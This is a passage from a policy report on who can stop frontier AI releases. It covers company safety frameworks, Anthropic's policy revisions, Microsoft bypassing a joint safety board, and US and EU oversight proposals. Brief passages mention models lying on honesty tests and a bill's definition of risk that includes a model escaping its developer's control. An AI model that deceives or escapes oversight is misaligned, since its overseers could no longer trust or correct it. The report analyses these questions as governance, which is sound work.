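The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the company was still making its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was going on, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Korbak said OpenAI told him, without details and with nothing in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni said he was told he had talked too much to outside safety groups. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from what he shared and had kept his managers informed. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened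 an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes. All three believe the stated reasons were pretexts.

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet establish why it dismissed the three researchers, because the company has not published the specific violations and the researchers cannot prove a motive. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can punish a real breach of its rules and still frighten other staff. The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else who talked to safety groups. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated similar breaches by staff who had no contact with outside evaluators.

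None of the three could stop a release. They could investigate, raise concerns and talk to evaluators, but only while OpenAI employed them. Even if OpenAI's account is right, employees who talk to evaluators now have reason to share less until the company writes down what they may share. A veto would not have protected the three from dismissal, but OpenAI would have found it much harder to explain firing someone who had just blocked a model.

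### Auditors and veto holders face different pressure

An auditor who can only report is easiest to weaken slowly, long before or after any particular launch. The company can cut the auditor's budget, narrow what they see, or ignore their reports. In September 2026 Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI about reports that it had restricted independent auditing of its agents' failures. He also objected that Astra was harder to audit than earlier models.

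People who want to launch a model can't just ignore a veto holder's objection. They have to get the veto holder's approval, appeal to someone more senior, or find someone else to decide. In 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, who led its work on catastrophic risks, to another research job. A former employee told Obsolete, for its article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Companies reassign managers for many reasons, so the move alone does not prove pressure.

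| Form of pressure | Works mainly against | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Auditor | Columbia's safety staff depended on the shuttle program for money |
| Access | Auditor | Reported limits on independent auditing at OpenAI |
| Dismissal | Auditor | The researchers' account of October 2026, which OpenAI disputes |
| Being ignored | Auditor | The FAA did not order the DC-10 changes that investigators recommended |
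| Deadlines | Veto holder | Drug approvals bunched just before the FDA's deadlines |
| Shifted burden of proof | Veto holder | Thiokol's engineers had to show that the booster would fail |
| Override | Veto holder | Griffin launched Discovery over two objections |
| Replacement | Veto holder | A company moves a safety lead and appoints someone more willing to approve |

Companies can dismiss veto holders and cut their budgets, as they can with auditors, but pressure on veto holders can work much faster. Thiokol's managers gave way within a few hours, so a rule that protects an overseer only after a lengthy complaint would have come too late for them.

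### Protections with a record

If criteria are fixed before the launch date approaches, an overseer doesn't have to invent and defend a limit at the last minute. But criteria help only if they cover the right thing. NASA's 31°F rule gave false comfort in 1986 because it covered the temperature of the air, not of the joints. An overseer therefore also needs the power to stop a launch for a reason that nobody wrote down, with the burden on the company to show that the new worry is unfounded. Rules can also limit what decision-makers may consider. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general require its directors to consider only the company's mission in safety decisions, not stockholders' financial interests.

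Written reasons for an override worked fairly well at NASA in 2006. They would have helped in 1986 if Marshall had been required to send Thiokol's first recommendation to its superiors along with the second. The people being overruled should write their own objection, since a summary by the manager who disagrees with them may leave out the strongest point.

McCarl, GAO's first head, had a 15-year term and only Congress could remove him, so Roosevelt had to put up with his rulings until the term ended in 1936. Roosevelt then left the office to an acting head for almost three years, which suggests that a fixed term also needs a deadline for naming a successor.

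Inspectors general have weaker protection. A president may remove them but must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In January 2025 President Donald Trump fired about 17 of them without doing so. That September a federal judge ruled that the firings had broken the law but declined to reinstate those who sued. An AI overseer whose only remedy for being fired is a court ruling eight months later could miss several model releases.

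A separate budget removes the simplest way to put pressure on an overseer, which is why the Columbia board wanted NASA headquarters to fund the technical authority it proposed. But the overseer still depends on whoever controls that budget. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds from the inspectors general's council, and websites it ran for a number of watchdogs went offline. A fee that AI companies must pay by law, at a rate fixed for several years, would be harder to cut off in the middle of a dispute.

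## Who can stop a release inside an AI company

Fixed terms and separate budgets protect an overseer only if the overseer already has the authority to refuse a release. The leading AI companies have published frameworks for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. In most, safety staff test and advise, and senior managers decide. OpenAI's written commitments go furthest. A committee of its directors can halt a release, and the company has promised two state attorneys general that the committee will keep that power.

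The table compares the frameworks. Anthropic's dates from July 2026 and the others from 2025.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, sometimes outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and a trust, which must approve in one situation only |
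| Google | Staff who write the safety case | Internal councils | Nobody named outside management |
| Meta | Research and product teams, other reviewers | A leadership team | Nobody named |
| xAI | Staff responsible for each risk | Management | Nobody named |

### OpenAI's advisers and its safety committee

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company rewrote in April 2025, covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. Staff test a new model and report which thresholds it has reached and what safeguards it has. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior employees from across the company, reviews these reports and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate can accept or reject the recommendation and decides whether to launch.

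The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a model that reaches a High or Critical threshold without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors chaired by Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, ranks above management. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee would receive briefings on the safety tests of major models and could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns. At the time, the only basis for this power was OpenAI's own commitment.

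In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation. It needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, so it made written commitments to them. Under these, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require safety measures up to and including halting a release. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, may not sit on the for-profit company's board but can attend its meetings as an observer. OpenAI would find these commitments much harder to abandon than its Preparedness Framework, which it can rewrite at any time, because the attorneys general can take it to court.

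The committee has a veto as this report defines the term, but an unusual one, because management makes the launch decision and a model goes out unless the committee steps in. An overworked or poorly informed committee would let a release through by doing nothing, as Portugal's audit court does when it misses a deadline. The committee also depends on management for its briefings. Its members were not far removed from the business, since in October 2025 the nonprofit and the company had the same directors except for Kolter.

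The public does not know how often the committee has used its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays until the company had taken certain precautions, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. If the committee never objects, the company may be careful, or the committee may be reluctant to object. A yearly count of the releases it reviewed, delayed and stopped would help outsiders tell which, without revealing secrets about the models.

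### A safety board that Microsoft bypassed

A company can bypass a board that has the power to stop a release. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor at the time, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major models before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval, using an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released.

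Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used OpenAI's models. It later confirmed that it had mixed in some results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, but did nothing to stop Microsoft from launching the product more widely. According to the journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 book on Sam Altman, an OpenAI director heard about the breach from an employee in the office, shortly after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

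The test was small, and nobody has shown that it caused serious harm. But it showed that a veto is weak if it relies on people asking for permission. In Chile an ordinary decree has no effect until the comptroller has dealt with it, whereas Microsoft had the model and could switch it on. For a model it runs on its own servers, a company could prevent this by designing its systems so that nobody can open access until the committee has entered its approval. Banks do something similar when they require two people to authorize a large transfer.

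### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. When tests suggest that a model is close to one, staff draw up a response plan. Before a model that has reached a level goes on general release, staff must write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body such as the AGI Safety Council must approve it. Since September 2025 the framework has required similar reviews for some large-scale uses inside the company.

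On paper, Google's councils have a veto because a release needs their approval. But the councils are part of Google's management, so one group of managers is checking another. An outsider would learn of a refusal only if Google announced it.

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, a leadership team decides how risky a model is after hearing from research and product teams. If the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, Meta stops developing it. If the model would substantially help with such an attack but not uniquely enable it, Meta must reduce the risk before releasing it. The team can also ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release.

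xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, published limits that anyone with access could check. Under its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as those about making weapons, and should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. The numbers remove some room for argument, but the honesty limit is loose enough to let through a model that lies 49 percent of the time. xAI also assigned people to be responsible for each risk. It did not name a committee that must approve a launch.

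### Anthropic's policy, version by version

Anthropic has changed its rules more openly than its rivals, moving from something like a veto toward audit. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, sorted models and protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic wrote that the system required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. No separate person held this veto. It was a commitment the company made for itself, and anyone could ask whether it had been kept.

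The table lists the changes that affect stopping a model, taken from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the company's list of past versions.

| Version | Effective | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Kept the pause, but required full assessments every six months instead of every three, and a reasoned case in place of tests fixed in advance |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Dropped a promise to design the tests for each safety level before reaching it |
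| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaced the company's unconditional pause with published risk reports and safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Made explicit that the company may pause whenever it thinks fit |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Let the company's trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
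| 3.4 | July 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for AI that automates research, and guaranteed the full risk report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Some of the early changes were sensible corrections. Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished its evaluations three days late and explains that the three-month schedule had led to rushed testing. Others are harder to judge, such as version 2.2, which took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic said it left out insiders because the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and few employees could steal a model. That may be right, but a company that sets its own limits can loosen them shortly before they apply.

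Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out the protections needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of model ability. If Anthropic could not provide them, it had to stop, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 has two sets of measures: those Anthropic will take regardless of other companies, and those the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

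### Who signs a risk report

Instead of the pause, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing. Its own experts draft the report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who carries out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with training and release. The officer's duties include approving such decisions, but the policy has no rule for what happens if the two disagree, so it is unclear whether the officer has a veto. The chief executive can presumably replace the officer.

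The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that chooses some of its directors, receive the decision afterward. Anthropic needs their approval only if its case for release relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already as dangerous. This exception is well chosen, because a company can use that argument to justify almost any release. In other cases the directors would have to intervene on their own initiative.

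Outside reviewers have even less power. Anthropic must bring one in only when it has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and has redacted so much of the public report that readers cannot judge the conclusions. The trust can ask for a review in other cases. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and is asked to publish an opinion within 30 days, so the opinion can appear about five weeks after the directors first saw the report. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board considers a report, and may later require this.

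Because the reports are published on a schedule, models can come out between them. At Anthropic's recent pace of a release every 66 days, one to three models would come out between reports. Anthropic partly fills this gap by publishing a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analyzed. Once a year it also hires an outside party to check whether it followed the policy's procedures, but not whether its judgments about risk were right.

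Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations, both involving a model that crosses the research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it must delay until its own protections match theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Neither duty applies in the most likely situation, a close race in which some companies are careful and others are not.

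### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' answers

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The risk to the world depends on what all the companies do. If one pauses while the rest carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused loses influence and the ability to do research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet. It also found that listing the exact protections for future models was too rigid, since nobody could say in advance which ones would work.

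The argument is reasonable for a long pause but weak for a short one, because Anthropic's rivals release a leading model roughly every ten weeks. A year's pause would leave Anthropic several models behind, while a month's would set it back little. The old policy could have required either, depending on how long the missing protection took to build. Perhaps Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause for a limited time, say up to eight weeks, and dropped only the open-ended one.

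The old promise was also less firm than many people thought, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had reserved the right to relax its requirements if rivals ignored similar limits. But it had benefited from being seen as the company that would stop.

Chris Painter of METR, who saw an early draft of version 3.0, told Time magazine that the change suggested methods of measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with what models could do. He also worried that without firm thresholds the danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Under the old rule, an outsider could in principle say that Anthropic had crossed a line and failed to stop. The main loss is that it is now much harder to show that the company has broken a promise, even if its report weighing risks against benefits is careless or wrong.

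Criticism of Anthropic grew as it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a statement on the company's risk-taking that the Center for AI Safety published the day before the November share sale. The statement has since gathered more than 1,000 signatures, some from Nobel laureates. Hendrycks founded the center, so this account comes from one of the company's critics.

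*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed, Lifland would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. He therefore agrees with Anthropic that a pause cannot last if others keep going, but disagrees about who should take the first step. He thinks an early pause would show China that the United States is serious.

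### What the reports have uncovered so far

The new system has already produced disclosures that a release veto would not have. The August 2026 risk report revealed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026). Because Anthropic was paying these contractors, a check on public launches would not have caught the fault. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict from its February report. Its willingness to publish this shows that it is taking the exercise seriously, though 11 months is a long time for such a fault to last.

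An outside audit can arrive after a company has already released a newer model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5 and covered the models Anthropic had on July 15, sixteen weeks earlier. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 in the meantime, and it released Fable 5.2 four days after the review appeared.

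Disagreements about thresholds matter because Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the one for automated research, and both the compulsory outside review and the remaining duties to delay depend on that decision. One way to cross this threshold is for AI to double the pace of progress. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR's researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's help accounted for much of the speedup. The policy uses a different measure, comparing overall progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, but the two are close enough to justify giving an independent body a say in the decision.

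METR had unusually good access, including a private version of the report and other internal data. Anthropic could redact confidential material from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. These terms are fair for an auditor, but they give METR no say over what Anthropic does next.

### Models that companies held back

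Companies have held models back voluntarily. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice postponed its first open-weight language model in years, the second time to run more safety tests. Sam Altman, its chief executive, pointed out that nobody could take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the model that August.

The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. Instead, it gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and about 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access.

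Anthropic withheld only general access, so this still counts as a release. The public first got a model of that class when Fable 5 came out nine weeks later, which gave the partners nine weeks to find and fix flaws. But Bloomberg reported in April that a small group of unauthorized people had gained access to the model through a contractor's systems.

Anthropic explained that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to restrict the model's release. The policy would therefore not have stopped the release of a model that Anthropic thought too dangerous for the public, and the public was relying on management's judgment, which in this case was cautious. Anthropic also delayed wide internal use for a 24-hour review of the model's behavior, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review it now carries out before internal use.

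OpenAI later restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request and slowed down GPT-6 Astra because of a limit in its own framework.

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic would extend the delay if it had not made enough progress by January. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

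News reports differ on what Anthropic paused. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, writes that the company paused general releases of new advanced models, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists pausing launches among its voluntary measures. The Associated Press describes only the delay to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Delaying pretraining also postpones any harm the model might do before its release.

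The announcement also bears on the collective action argument. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, yet Anthropic accepted the delay alone. Its shares closed nearly 16 percent higher that day. Investors may have welcomed the caution, but rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had also spread over the weekend, so the rise is poor evidence that delay benefits a company. The decision does show that a leading company can withstand a pause of this length.

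Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Anthropic's management chose both holds and could end either at any time. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days as a rule for the whole industry.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Nvidia mainly makes the chips the others use to train their models. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

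The companies agreed to adopt strong internal controls and monitor their models' safety themselves. An independent external auditor would assess whether the controls worked, and a committee of each company's board would read the reports of the internal and external auditors. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law later.

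The accord gives nobody outside a company the power to stop a release, and a company that breaks it faces no penalty. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have a motive to expose each other's failures, but they cannot see inside each other's companies, and the auditors report to the board of the company that hired them. The board committee is the only body in the plan with real power, since directors can overrule a chief executive. Its task under the accord is to evaluate reports, so the directors would have to decide for themselves to stop a release.

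The commitments had no dates for two months, until December 3, when the White House published a timetable agreed with the companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to set up an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold the first meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the government task force that negotiated the dates.

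So far the accord has produced a timetable. Anthropic has separately begun working with evaluators based inside the company, as Amodei had promised before the accord (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The timetable doesn't specify when the auditors must finish or whether they must publish, so a report could easily arrive after the company has replaced the model.

The choice of auditor will matter as much as the date. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on keeping Anthropic and similar companies as clients. A firm that made its living auditing the accord's six signatories would fail that test. The companies could reduce the problem by letting the board committee choose the auditor and by hiring it for a fixed term of several years, so that it would not lose next year's contract over an unwelcome report.

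## What governments can do before a release

The September accord is voluntary, so a government that wants to be sure it can stop a dangerous model needs legal powers. The weakest is disclosure, which requires a company to publish its safety plans and test results. Access is stronger, because officials can test the model themselves before its release. A hold is stronger still, and a veto, the power to block a release, is the strongest. As of December 2026, American states require disclosure, and the federal government gets access if a company agrees. Congress is considering several ways to stop a release but has passed none of them.

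### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to disclose what those models can do. According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, neither law lets a regulator halt a release or requires any particular safeguard. SB 53 addresses harm on the scale of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, but a company whose model might cause such harm only has to report what it is doing about the risk.

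Earlier bills in California and New York went further. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties. It would also have required developers to test their models and build in a way to shut them down. Critics argued that computing power was a poor measure of danger and that the shutdown rule would discourage open-source development, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a RAISE Act with a similar ban, but the final version left the ban out.

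Such a ban is weaker than a veto, since the company would have judged the risk itself, without prior review by an official. The state could have gone to court if it disagreed, and a state attorney general who learned of a dangerous model before its launch would have had legal grounds to ask a judge to stop it. The laws that passed provide no such grounds.

The case for disclosure is that lawmakers do not yet know enough to write stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design their own safety practices and the state checks what they claim. Illinois has followed California and New York, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds the same three elements in all their laws: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Disclosure is a sensible way to learn over several releases, because regulators can compare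 what companies predicted with what happened. But a report published on launch day comes too late to affect that launch.

### Up to 30 days with a model

Government testers began with voluntary agreements. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to get access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not require anyone to publish the test results, and they left out other leading developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute also relies on companies' cooperation for early access. Both governments tested Claude Fable 5 before its release.

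In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic testing and wants at least $100 million a year. The several-month audits that Brundage and colleagues recommend cost perhaps $1 million each, so the current budget would pay for about 15, roughly the number of leading models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released in 2026.

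On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

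The 30 days come before the first outside customers get the model, which is the right time for a check meant to prevent harm from any release, including a limited one. But the threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

The Congressional Research Service adds that the scheme could miss dangerous models if a major developer declined to take part or if 30 days was too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would give attackers a target.

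The order does not require the company to wait for an answer. If the testers have not finished after 30 days, the company can release the model, which amounts to deemed clearance. The company could also ignore a request from the testers for 60 days. But the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so it could not sue to hold the testers to the 30-day limit.

### Why critics call it a license

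Section 3(c) of the order bars officials from using Section 3 to create a mandatory license or approval for new models, but Section 5 preserves every power agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export powers to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

That threat, which the head of the export bureau has mentioned to Congress, makes "voluntary" arrangements less voluntary. OpenAI soon limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Sexton likewise writes that a standing government veto over releases "is already the status quo".

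The description fairly captures the pressure on companies, but a real license has rules that a company can read. In mid-October the administration had still not published the framework the order required. Conner points out that this left it unclear which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether companies can share their models with other governments. Outsiders also cannot tell whether officials treat the 30 days as a limit or as the start of a negotiation. If a leading company stayed out and launched a covered model without repercussions, that would be good evidence that the scheme is voluntary.

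### Europe can recall a model but does not approve it

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on providers of general-purpose models. Providers whose models pose "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole European market, public health or security, must assess and reduce those risks. The European Commission's powers to enforce these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026.

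Under the act, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and ask the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The fine for refusing can reach 3 percent of the company's annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

A company can put its model on the European market without the Commission's approval and wait to see whether the Commission objects. The Commission's power is therefore closer to withdrawal than to a veto, and it has the same weakness as withdrawal with open-weight models.

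According to Just Security, neither the act nor its accompanying guidance specifies how far a company must reduce a risk. The company decides first, and the Commission would have to argue afterward that the company had not done enough. The Commission does have a published procedure and a court above it, both of which would have helped in June 2026.

### The Senate talks

A plan under negotiation in the Senate would let the government block the release of some AI models that it judges unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The plan would also impose a duty of care, requiring AI developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators are John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), drawing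 on Reuters, reports that they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said that any agreement had to make developers work with government experts.

Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might get the power to ask a developer for proof that it is taking reasonable steps. This could matter as much as the power to block a release, because an official who can demand evidence does not have to wait for an evaluator to report a problem.

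Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by September 29. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November elections and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A bill to give the government 45 days of access to models also stalled that day. Those 45 days would take up nearly two-thirds of a ten-week interval between releases, unless testing overlapped with training.

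Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill in mid-September, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). In the House, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models the department considers too dangerous, and would require companies to build the means to do so, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

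### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23 with four colleagues. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, published in June.

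*Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes duties that would increase with a developer's size. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks by the time it releases the model. Larger developers would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The largest, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator would continuously judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

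The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, acting criminally without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. An imminent risk is "present or impending". Read literally, only the risk has to be present, and the disaster itself may be months away, though a court might read the definition more strictly.

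An emergency order would work as follows:

1. An evaluator who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the secretary, who can also act without a referral.
2. The secretary warns the company and gives it a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
3. The secretary may then issue a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
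4. At the hearing, the secretary must show the evidence and prove that it is adequate. A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new written finding based on the current facts.

Under the bill, a model can be released unless the secretary acts to stop it, and the restrictions on a model end when its order lapses. The secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Together, the two orders could stop a model for 135 days without being renewed. In that time, a leading company usually releases one or two successors. The June letter to Anthropic, by contrast, had no end date.

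The company would have the least protection in the first 45 days. The secretary could appoint the hearing officer, and no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, though the company could immediately argue that the law was unconstitutional. A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. But the company and Congress would get the reasons in writing, and the secretary would have to publish final orders.

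The bill would also limit the government's ability to repeat June's procedure. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk except under these rules. But an official who cited a lesser danger to national security might still be able to use export law. Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, so it is hard to say whether the bill would have blocked it.

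Critics think the bill does too little before a release. Sexton points out that it never requires anyone, inside or outside government, to decide whether a model should be blocked before its public release. A suspension is possible before launch, but only if somebody raises the alarm. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, the bill also does little to set up the body that would run the system. The Institute for Law & AI had argued that the June draft should not pass as written, but that a similar bill would be "an excellent first step" if it overrode fewer state laws and gave federal officials somewhat stronger powers.

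Another weakness is that officials could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the law until Congress changes it.

Evaluators would earn their fees from the companies they judge, which encourages leniency. But an evaluator could lose its license if a model it had passed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had already reported the fault and recommended a fix. The bill also shields evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the license would be their main risk. This gives them good reason to report faults promptly and little reason to worry about reporting too many.

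### Anthropic's own draft

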